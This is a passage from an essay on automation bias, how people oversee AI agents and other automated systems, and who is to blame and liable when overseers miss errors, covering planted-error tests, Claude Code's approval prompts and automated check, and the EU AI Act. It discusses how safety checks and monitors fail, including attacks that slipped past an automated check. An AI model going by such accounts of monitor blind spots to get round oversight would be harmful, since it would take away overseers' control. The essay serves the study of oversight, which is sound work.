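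In the same experiment, people working in pairs made just as many of both kinds of error as people working alone. A second person may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it appears. In Uber's car, though, a colleague might at least have stopped the operator from streaming a television show.

Seeing a computer fail may teach people more than being warned that it can. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. They told everyone that the computer could be wrong, but only half of the trainees saw it fail during training. That half later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but still not completely. The experiment was too small to provide much evidence on whether seeing failures also made people less likely to follow wrong diagnoses.

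### Does being answerable make people more careful?

Blaming a user for missing an error might make other users pay more attention. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a mild version of this in another flight-simulation experiment in 2000, by telling some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who were answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Being answerable for other things, such as response time, did not have the same benefit.

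By contrast, telling professional airline pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect in a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Telling people they will be accountable may add little if their job already involves that expectation.

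Paying people for accuracy can also make them more careful. In one of the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones. Payment combined with feedback had a similar effect on Shaw and Nave's participants.

In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of experiments on accountability. They concluded that it encourages careful thinking mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain how they decided, to an audience whose opinion they don't know. If they know the audience's opinion, they tend to conform to it. The developer who read every line because colleagues would ask about it was working under roughly the conditions that encourage careful thinking. Someone who clicks through a coding agent's prompts usually isn't, because even though the user may be responsible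 under the product's terms, nobody asks how they decided unless something goes badly wrong.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, organisations will find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. If an AI fails once in a thousand cases, a reviewer who checks nothing looks as good as a diligent one in the other 999, so an employer who rewards good outcomes will mostly reward both equally.

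The threat of blame can also make people defer to an AI when they shouldn't, as doctors might if they expect jurors to be harsher on them for overruling it. These trials therefore support regularly asking people how they reached their decisions. They give much less support to the idea that occasionally punishing someone after an accident makes everyone else more careful.

### Monitoring drivers' attention

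Carmakers can use sensors that detect hands on the wheel, or cameras pointed at the driver's eyes, to check whether drivers are supervising an automated system. If a driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly insistent warnings and may eventually switch off the assistance.

In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues published an experiment on whether drivers who are kept attentive will intervene when a self-driving car needs them to. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself reliably for about half an hour, then approached a stationary car or a large bag in its lane that it would not avoid. The researchers had explained the system's limits to some drivers, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to avoid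 it.

Drivers also adapt to the warnings. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, published a study of 14 people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot for about a month. The drivers learned to respond within a few seconds, usually by nudging the wheel, so fewer warnings escalated. The researchers doubted that this made the drivers more attentive.

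Better monitoring would probably have caught Uber's operator, who spent a third of the trip looking down. But it can't detect whether a driver who is watching the road understands that the car is about to fail. Measuring how long a user of an AI product spends on each approval prompt would have the same limitation.

### Planting threats in baggage

Airports test baggage screeners during ordinary work with software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or lets the bag through, the software reveals that the threat was a test. Screeners get practice and feedback, and their employer can measure their performance without waiting for a real threat.

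The best evidence that this could work comes from laboratory experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007. They had already found that people miss far more targets when targets are rare, and they tested several remedies. Most failed, but it helped to interrupt the search with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. Afterwards, people missed fewer rare targets, even without feedback. They also raised more false alarms, because they had become more willing to report a target rather than better at recognising one.

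High scores on planted images also don't guarantee that screeners will catch real threats. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although the airports used threat image projection. The tests covered searches of passengers as well as bags, so the result doesn't measure X-ray screening alone.

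Companies could use the same method with AI agents. Anthropic's planted-command test measured each tester's attention only once, so it couldn't show whether regular tests would improve attention. Regular tests would let employers avoid the problem that Bastani and Cachon describe, because a reviewer who checks nothing would soon have a visibly poor score.

### Changing the whole workflow

These measures all try to make people better at reviewing the same cases. An organisation can also change which cases people review. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened on their visual puzzles if the software had kept the AI's answer whenever the AI was confident and used the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule would have corrected 31.2% of the AI's errors, slightly fewer than the 37.5% that people corrected, but it would have rejected only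 5% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 24% for people. These figures were calculated after the experiment, so they are an estimate of what such a system might achieve.

A much larger trial tested AI in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

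Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI detected 338 of the 420 cancers (80.5%) diagnosed at screening or before the next screening, compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) under the standard procedure. False alarms were no more common with AI. Earlier results from the trial showed that the AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. The number diagnosed between screenings fell from 93 to 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been growing too slowly to ever harm the woman, in which case finding them would not have helped her.

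The trial compared two complete procedures, so it can't show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. Low risk scores might have made some radiologists less careful, and the AI's help elsewhere might have outweighed the harm. The overall result matters more to patients, but it is evidence for a better screening system rather than for better human oversight. Claude Code's auto mode similarly moves routine checking from the user to software, though no randomised trial has tested the whole arrangement.

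An individual radiologist could not have made this change, because it required a screening programme to buy the software and reassign its staff. The table shows who could introduce each measure. The figures come from very different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the measures.

| Measure | Missed errors | Correct outputs wrongly rejected | Cost | Who can introduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | More in several trials; fewer where they made checking easier | Usually fewer | Reading time, unjustified confidence | Provider |
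| Links to sources | 78% to 68% | No clear change | Time to open and read them | Provider |
| Highlighting uncertain words | 56% to 38% | Possibly more | Time, lower opinion of the product | Provider |
| Cognitive forcing | 64% to 48% | Probably more | Time, annoyance | Provider or deployer |
| Disclaimer | 56% to 44% | No clear change | Very little, but may wear off | Provider or deployer |
| Training about automation bias | Fewer commission errors, no change in omission errors | Not known | Staff time | Deployer |
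| Having to justify decisions | Fewer among students, no clear change among pilots | Not known | Supervisors' time, defensive decisions | Deployer or professional body |
| Attention monitoring | 28% of drivers still crashed | Not applicable | Unnecessary warnings | Carmaker or regulator |
| Planted threats | Fewer in the laboratory | More false alarms | Time spent on tests | Deployer, with the provider's help |
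| AI-supported mammography | 26% to 20% of cancers | No clear change in false alarms | New software and procedures, possibly unnecessary treatment | Screening programme |

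## Arguments for and against excusing users who fail to intervene

Users can't introduce most of these measures themselves. A programmer can't redesign the prompts she answers, and a radiologist can't reorganise a screening programme. If the companies that could make such changes leave a product in a state where most people miss its dangerous errors, it seems unfair to blame one user for missing one. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

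1. A person is blameworthy for failing to intervene only if they had a fair chance to notice the problem and act on it.
2. With some products, as people ordinarily use them, most people do not notice.
3. The provider or deployer could have foreseen this and changed the arrangement at reasonable cost.
4. Responsibility for the failure therefore moves from the user towards the provider or deployer.

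The argument has two gaps. First, most people can fail to do something they had a fair chance to do. Many drivers speed, for instance, and nearly all of them could have driven more slowly. Second, the word "moves" implies that the user loses whatever responsibility the company gains, which may not be true.

### Who makes the argument

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave the idea its best-known name, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but no instrument directly displayed the water level. The operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps because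 they thought there was too much water. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Elish is writing about how the press and the public assign blame, not about legal liability, and she doesn't think every complex system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. If a technician quickly typed an incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it hadn't, so the technician gave another. Blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had spent months on the cause before the accidents became public. The term "moral crumple zone" therefore describes a danger of misplaced blame, and showing that blame is misplaced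 in a particular case requires examining what the operator could have done.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) say in *Humans in the Loop* that it can be legitimate to hold a person responsible who has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. They also explain that companies appoint people who lack these, even people with no real influence on the outcome, because the developer can avoid liability if the law places it on the last human decision-maker. IDx-DR is a rare exception. It diagnoses eye disease without a clinician's involvement, so the product carries its own malpractice insurance.

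Lawmakers often add a person to an automated system because they expect human flexibility to make up for the machine's rigidity, but the result can just as easily be as slow as a person and as rigid as a machine. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

Green (2022) applies similar reasoning to public agencies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies demand, and that the policies still make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. When something goes wrong, blame then shifts from the agency's leaders and the software's vendor to frontline staff. Green would require an institution to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before using the algorithm, and he doubts training alone would solve the problem.

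### People whose job is to check

Many overseers are professionals who accepted a duty to check and are paid for it. An American aviation rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion piece in a computing magazine, likewise treats the AI as the co-pilot and the person as the pilot, "the one held accountable". One advantage of this approach is that someone always has to answer for the result and knows it beforehand.

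But accepting a duty doesn't make a person able to perform it. According to the same article, even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, so an employer can't get eight hours of continuous vigilance by paying for it. Professional duty adds most to blame when the check is feasible, as it was for the New York lawyers who could have looked up their citations. A professional who can't feasibly do the check has a duty to say so, and perhaps to refuse the role.

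The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, another of Elish's cases, is harder to judge. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The crew could have recovered by lowering the nose, which is basic airmanship, and they had about four minutes before the plane hit the sea.

These pilots had much worse information. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Trained pilots should have recognised a stall, but the cockpit made it much harder. The case suggests that operators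 can have more or less of a fair chance to intervene, so poor design can reduce their blame without removing it.

### Users who switch the safeguards off

A user may have had a fair chance to prevent the harm well before the moment of failure. Philosophers call it tracing when they base blame on an earlier choice. A drunk driver who can't brake in time is still to blame, because they chose to drive. Similarly, someone who turns off an agent's permission prompts may have no chance to stop a harmful command, but had plenty of time to think about the setting.

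How much disabling a safeguard counts against a user depends on why they did it. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues report that its captain had learned to distrust a new navigation system with repeated glitches and often ran it in a backup manual mode, which disabled built-in safeguards. The system's faults gave him a reason to do this. If a safeguard is so tiresome or unreliable that sensible people turn it off, its designer is partly responsible.

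Anthropic says users look for ways around its prompts because of approval fatigue. That makes bypassing them foreseeable, but it can still be a bad choice. A user has much less excuse if the product offered a safer option that was just as convenient.

### What an average shows about one person

Some testers in Anthropic's planted-command study refused the dangerous command, so it was possible to notice it. The fact that 86% approved it doesn't prove that a user who approves such a command had no chance of noticing the danger, because most of the testers may have been careless.

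Still, the average affects what an observer can infer from one person's mistake. Suppose that half of a product's users are careful and catch 25% of dangerous commands, while the other half are careless and catch about 2%, which roughly matches the study's overall rate. If we know only that a user missed a command, the probability that she is careful falls from 50% to 43%. Now suppose that a clearer prompt lets careful users catch 95% of dangerous commands and careless ones 20%. The same mistake then lowers the probability that she is careful to 6%, so a missed command is much stronger evidence of carelessness when the prompt is clear.

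An average miss rate can be strong evidence against a product's design even when it is poor evidence against an individual user. A provider designs for thousands of people at once, so if 86% of them miss a certain kind of command, it can predict about 860 misses in every 1,000, regardless of which users are careful.

None of this shows that the testers were unable to notice the dangerous commands. They had nothing at stake, and some may not have cared. Researchers could test this by paying people for each dangerous command they catch, or by telling them that one is coming. The problem would be motivation or expectation if most people then caught it, and the prompt itself if most still missed it. Circumstances also seem to matter, since testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

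### What companies know, and what they would rather not know

Providers and deployers have had general warnings about inattention since Bainbridge's 1983 paper, and they may know much more about their own products. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators later found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. According to Crootof and colleagues, Boeing had knowingly misled the US aviation regulator about that system, so the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it. Boeing could hardly blame the pilots for ignorance it had helped to cause.

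However, holding companies responsible for what they can foresee may discourage them from investigating risks. A company that plants dangerous commands as a test and publishes the results produces a figure that can be used against it in court, while a competitor that never runs the test can say it didn't know about the risk. If companies were responsible only for risks they actually knew about, they would be better off not testing.

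The best answer is to judge a company by what it should have found out. A planted-error test is not very expensive for a firm with millions of users, so failing to run one can itself be a fault. Green's proposal, written for government agencies, goes further and would bar an institution from using its system without evidence. Applying that rule to every private product would be a much larger step.

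How a company responds to the results also matters. Anthropic published its testers' poor performance when it announced an automated check as the new default. A company that found the same thing and changed nothing would deserve much more blame.

### Putting a price on prevention

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for which precautions are reasonable, in a case about a barge that broke loose when nobody was on board to look after it. Under the Hand formula, a person has a duty to take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

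We can apply the formula to a provider that relies on permission prompts but could use an automated check instead. For every 1,000 dangerous commands, reviewers who catch 13.6% miss 864, and a check that catches 89% misses 110, so the check prevents 754 more. To compare that benefit with the cost, we need more numbers, most of which are invented here for illustration.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
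|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed |
| Average loss when one runs | $500 | Assumed |
| Cost of running the check | 1 cent per command | Assumed |
| Harmless commands wrongly blocked | 0.4% | Anthropic's test of an earlier version |
| Cost of each wrong block | $2 | Assumed, as two minutes of work at $60 an hour |

A million commands would include 1,000 dangerous ones, and the check would prevent 754 losses of $500 each, or $377,000. It would cost $10,000 to run and about $8,000 in wrong blocks. The benefit is about 20 times the cost, so the provider clearly owes the precaution. If the other numbers stayed the same, the benefit would exceed the cost unless dangerous commands were rarer than about 1 in 21,000.

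The check also saves the time people spend on prompts. At eight seconds each, roughly the pace in the experiment on email, travel and shopping, a million prompts take about 2,200 hours, worth $133,000. On these assumptions, the check saves money even without counting any harm it prevents. Anthropic has stopped charging most individual and team customers for the small amount of extra computing its check uses, so the main drawback for them is that it sometimes blocks actions it shouldn't.

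Users can owe precautions too. With these numbers, the expected loss from each command is 50 cents, and eight seconds of reading costs about 13 cents. A user who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands prevents only about 7 cents of loss per prompt, so reading isn't worth her time unless she can catch more than about 27%. If the average loss were $50,000, as it might be on a company's live systems, even a 1% chance of catching the error would justify the eight seconds. How carefully a user should read therefore depends on both what the agent can access and how likely she is to catch an error.

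The calculation leaves out several things that could change the result:

- Anthropic's August study gave no false-alarm rate. In this example, though, the check would have to block about 18% of harmless commands before its costs exceeded its benefits.
- The average may hide the worst losses. If the 110 commands that the check missed did about eight times as much damage each as the 864 that reviewers missed, the total harm would be the same.
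- Everyone who uses the same check shares its blind spots, and attackers can study them. The safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's check with synthetic attacks, and it missed 12% of them before improvements and 7% afterwards.
- Other precautions may be cheaper or better. A backup or a delay before permanent deletion would help even when both the user and the check fail.
- Some losses have no sensible price, such as a family's only photographs. The formula also ignores who suffers the loss, although it seems worse to risk a stranger's data than one's own.

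A company could dispute any of these numbers, but if it kept the prompts as its main safeguard, it would have to explain which number was wrong by enough to matter.

### Does the user lose what the company gains?

Moral responsibility need not be a fixed amount divided among the people at fault. If two guards both sleep through a burglary, each is fully to blame. Likewise, a user who fails to intervene isn't excused because the provider left out a safeguard it could easily have added. The user is excused only if they didn't have a fair chance to intervene.

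Excusing the user and blaming the provider often go together because one design can justify both. A cryptic prompt is a fault in the product and also a reason that the user didn't understand. But either judgment can be right without the other. If the prompt clearly warns that a command will erase the company's records and the user approves it while watching a film, the user is to blame, and the provider may be too if it could easily have made the deletion reversible. If an unprecedented fault causes harm even though the user and the provider were both careful, perhaps neither is to blame. Compensation works differently because the loss has a definite size and a court may have to divide it, as the Florida jury did between Tesla and its driver.

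Dividing it may be hardest when the person was most involved. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the theory of computation to distinguish three kinds of arrangement, which they illustrate with a route planner:

- In trivial monitoring, the software offers one route, and the driver can only accept or reject it.
- In an endpoint action, the software offers several routes, and the driver chooses.
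- In an involved interaction, the driver and the software plan the trip together through many questions and answers.

Each question shows the person something about how the software is working, so a back-and-forth interaction is easier to explain than a single output from a black box. But when dozens of human and machine choices affect each other, it is harder to tell which of them caused a bad result. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explaining a system and assigning responsibility for it "unavoidable".

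"Unavoidable" seems too strong. If a company keeps a full record, investigators may be able to rerun the process with one human answer changed and see whether the outcome changes. This won't always work, especially with agents that act differently each time. A programmer who answers sixty prompts has also influenced the agent sixty times, but may still have little idea what it is doing. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn that frequent interaction can conceal superficial engagement.

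When nobody can separate the causes of an agent's mistake, one proposal is that courts look to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. The comparison is limited because each employer had wrongly exposed the worker, whereas a user may have done nothing wrong, and because there is no obvious unit for measuring a user's contribution to an agent's mistake. Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma within months, so that victims could recover full compensation from any one liable employer.

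Chiodo and colleagues don't excuse people who are deliberately malicious or seriously negligent, though they would still expect designers to guard against them. They go too far in writing that the law failed to hold Uber accountable "in any way or form" for the Tempe crash. Uber faced no criminal charges, but it settled with the victim's family.

Even when a company deserves much of the blame, the injured person may get no compensation from it. Charlotte Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that existing legal rules and contracts that limit liability distance the makers of AI products from the harm they cause. She proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, who made the decisions about the product. Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on oversight usually centres on the operator and pays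 less attention to the person affected by the decision. Excusing an operator may be fair to the operator, but it is bad for the victim if nobody else has to pay.

### Would excusing users make them careless?

Users who expect to be excused may stop trying to catch mistakes. If a programmer knows that everyone will blame the provider for a bad command, she has one less reason to read commands before running them. This is a serious objection to excusing users, even if every premise of the argument for excusing them is true, because a rule can be fair to individuals and still have bad effects.

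The evidence that blame makes people more careful is mixed, though. Holding people accountable helped students but had no clear benefit for airline pilots. Users who are excused still have other reasons to be careful, since they may lose their files, their employer's trust or their job. And excusing users for missing what hardly anyone could see doesn't require excusing those who ignored a plain warning or gave an agent access it didn't need.

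If users take the blame, a provider also has less incentive to improve a weak safeguard, even though one change by the provider can protect many more people than any user can by paying closer attention. It is sensible to hold each party responsible for the precautions it could realistically have taken. For users, these are often decisions about backups and access, made calmly before the agent starts work.

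### One command, three versions

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to tidy an old project. After 59 harmless commands, the agent reaches one that will delete her company's live customer database. The command is a single line that doesn't show the database is live, and there is no recent backup. She could face this command, with the same judgement, in three situations.

| Version | Power to stop it | Information | Time |
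|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompts | She can refuse | The command, but not its effect | No fixed limit, but 59 interruptions already |
| Prompts disabled | Only through the settings she chose | A general warning | As long as she likes before starting |
| Employer's quota | She can refuse, but falls behind if she stops to check | The command, but not its effect | About six seconds |

Suppose a user clicks "allow" on her sixtieth default prompt, and the command erases a live customer database. Testers at that stage caught only about 5% of dangerous commands, so her click is little evidence that she was less careful than others, and she deserves only mild blame for it. She may deserve more for letting an agent reach a live database that had no backup, if that was her decision. If the provider already had a much better check but left the prompts as the default, it bears a large part of the responsibility.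 If no such check existed, the provider should at least have made the prompt describe what the command would do. If the prompt had plainly said that the command would erase the live customer database, approving it would have been a serious lapse.

In the second version, she had disabled the prompts, so the command ran without her approval. The Claude Code option that disables them has "dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic describes it as unsafe in most situations. So she is to blame for choosing the setting, but not for missing a command she never saw.

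The seriousness of her choice to disable the prompts depends on how much protection she gave up. Prompts at that stage would have stopped a dangerous command about 5% of the time, so disabling them raised the chance that one would run from about 95% to 100%. Disabling an automated check with an 89% success rate would have raised that chance from 11% to 100%. Both choices ignore a warning, but disabling the check is far more reckless. If her only options were endless prompts or none at all, the provider keeps much of the responsibility. If she could have switched to the automated check with a keystroke, as Claude Code users now can, she has little excuse.

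The provider could also have required a separate confirmation before deleting a live database, even from users who had switched off every other check. Anthropic built a similar safeguard into auto mode, whose check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

In the third version, the programmer's employer expects her to review 600 commands an hour, and she approves this one in six seconds. Crootof and colleagues call this kind of position a goal conflict, citing NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Its maker insists that doctors decide for themselves, but a doctor who prescribes to a high-risk patient against the software's advice may face prosecution. The programmer is likewise free to read each command carefully,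 but she would then fall short of what her employer expects. Hindi (2025), a University of Michigan news item, quotes Green as saying that real overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

The employer set the pace, so it bears most of the responsibility. The provider bears less, unless it sold the product by promising that people could review commands safely at that speed. The programmer has a duty to tell her employer that she can't review a command properly in six seconds, but that duty is weaker if complaining could get her fired. If she did complain and the employer kept the quota, she deserves little blame.

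The Hand formula suggests that the employer should have given her extra time for the riskiest commands, if software could identify them. Another 24 seconds for every command would cost 40 cents each time, which is hard to justify when the expected loss per command is 50 cents and she would still miss many errors. But suppose the software flagged the riskiest 1% of commands, including all the dangerous ones, and one in ten flagged commands was dangerous. If the extra time raised her chance of catching each dangerous command by 20 percentage points, it would prevent an average loss of $10 for every 40 cents spent. She would need about two and a half extra minutes an hour.

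## How liability law and the EU AI Act treat predictable inattention

An employer that sets an impossible quota may deserve most of the blame, but the law decides whether anyone can make the employer change the quota or pay for the damage. In the European Union, the AI Act will require companies to make oversight of risky systems workable before anyone is hurt, and a new directive on defective products will help injured people get compensation afterwards. American courts mostly rely on older rules about negligence and product defects.

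### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules on human oversight cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and many medical devices, so software that grades exams or reads X-rays would generally count. An ordinary coding agent would not count unless someone used it for a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle-safety rules.

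Article 14 sets out the provider's duties. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight has to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines partly by how people can be expected to behave. The provider can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, overseers must be able to:

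- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

A person who is merely present doesn't satisfy these requirements. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a legal paper, explains that under the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, a company can't take a system out of that category by adding a reviewer who is unable to overturn its output.

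When AI identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the EU AI Act requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. In Linda Skitka's flight simulator, pairs working together made as many errors as individuals. Separate checks may do better if the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

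Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The article sets no limit on workload, but an employer that expected someone to review 600 high-risk decisions an hour would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support.

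Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The Act doesn't entitle victims to compensation.

### Why a duty to raise awareness is hard to enforce

The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload, training and the choice of staff. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) calls this a "tense asymmetry". The provider controls the screen and the instructions, so the maker of a radiology tool can warn doctors about automation bias, but it can't stop a hospital from giving them too many scans. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should also have to make overseers aware of the bias, because Article 26 requires competence and training. This reading is plausible,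 but no court has tested it.

Awareness is also a weak goal. A provider could add one sentence about automation bias to the manual and consider its duty met. In Skitka's experiment, learning about the bias reduced only commission errors. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers must check whether their measures work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Sterz and colleagues likewise interpret "effectively" as a minimum standard for oversight. This seems right, since a notice that changes nobody's behaviour doesn't reduce risk. But providers can point out that overseers' abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate".

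Stronger measures can cause the opposite problem. A provider that wants to avoid a fine might encourage overseers to distrust everything, which would harm the deployer and the people affected when overseers wrongly reject outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error to keep people in charge.

To prove a violation, a regulator would have to show what overseers were aware of or that they were biased. A single bad decision can't prove either, and recreating the work as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators and courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, including what the overseers were told and how quickly they made decisions. A log showing six seconds per decision would be useful evidence.

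Sometimes there is also no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring tool whose provider considers the results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, and an overseer might reasonably decide that such a small difference doesn't show unfairness. If the overseer approves the list, nobody can tell from the result whether she used her judgement or just followed the tool.

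Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Companies would then have to update their safeguards as the evidence changed. At present, that research would be more useful for ruling out weak measures, such as explanations that nobody can check, than for choosing one that reliably works.

The Act also has an exemption that may not account for automation bias. A provider can decide that a system in a listed area, such as education, isn't high-risk if it meets certain conditions. One condition covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". But a reviewer with automation bias may follow the system anyway. The provider must document its decision but doesn't need an authority's approval before the product goes on sale.

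Data-protection law treats human review more realistically. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally decides. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data-protection law.

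### The delay until 2027 and 2028

The main high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

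Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting Article 14. It might also have a reason not to redesign a poor review screen, if the change were large enough to end the exemption.

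The same regulation weakened a duty that covers all AI systems, including coding agents. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to "support the development" of that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Europe's new rules on compensation

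The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if nobody was careless. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. If a company updates an AI agent every few weeks, courts may have to decide which version counts as a new product.

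A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse in concentration by someone using machinery. A person who approves a dangerous command after fifty harmless ones has arguably had a similar lapse.

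Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards* notes that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists or comes out later, so a new automated check wouldn't by itself prove that the older approval prompts were defective.

Injured people normally have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes this easier. Once they show that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as approval logs or the results of planted-error tests. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court can also presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut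 either presumption.

A court also presumes a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Article 14 of the AI Act looks like such a rule. Once it applies, a victim could therefore support a claim for compensation by showing that the product did not allow effective oversight, although the AI Act itself provides no route to compensation.

Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult to argue about inattention, which researchers have studied for decades.

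Evidence may still disappear before an injured person sues, because they have three years to do so after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, while a deployer may be allowed to delete its logs after six months. The directive's disclosure rule also covers only the parties to the case, so a patient who sues the maker of a radiology tool would have to rely on national law to get any records that only the hospital holds.

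### Who pays when the overseer was also at fault

Under the directive, the effect of an overseer's mistake depends on who was hurt. Suppose a defective AI tool wrongly clears a brain scan and a radiologist misses the bleed. The manufacturer must compensate the patient in full, because another person's mistake doesn't reduce its liability. It may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. But if the overseer is the person harmed, a court can reduce or refuse compensation because of the overseer's own fault.

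Under the directive, a contract can't limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. Anthropic's statement that users remain responsible for everything Claude does would therefore not defeat a valid claim, although a court could consider whether the user had been careless.

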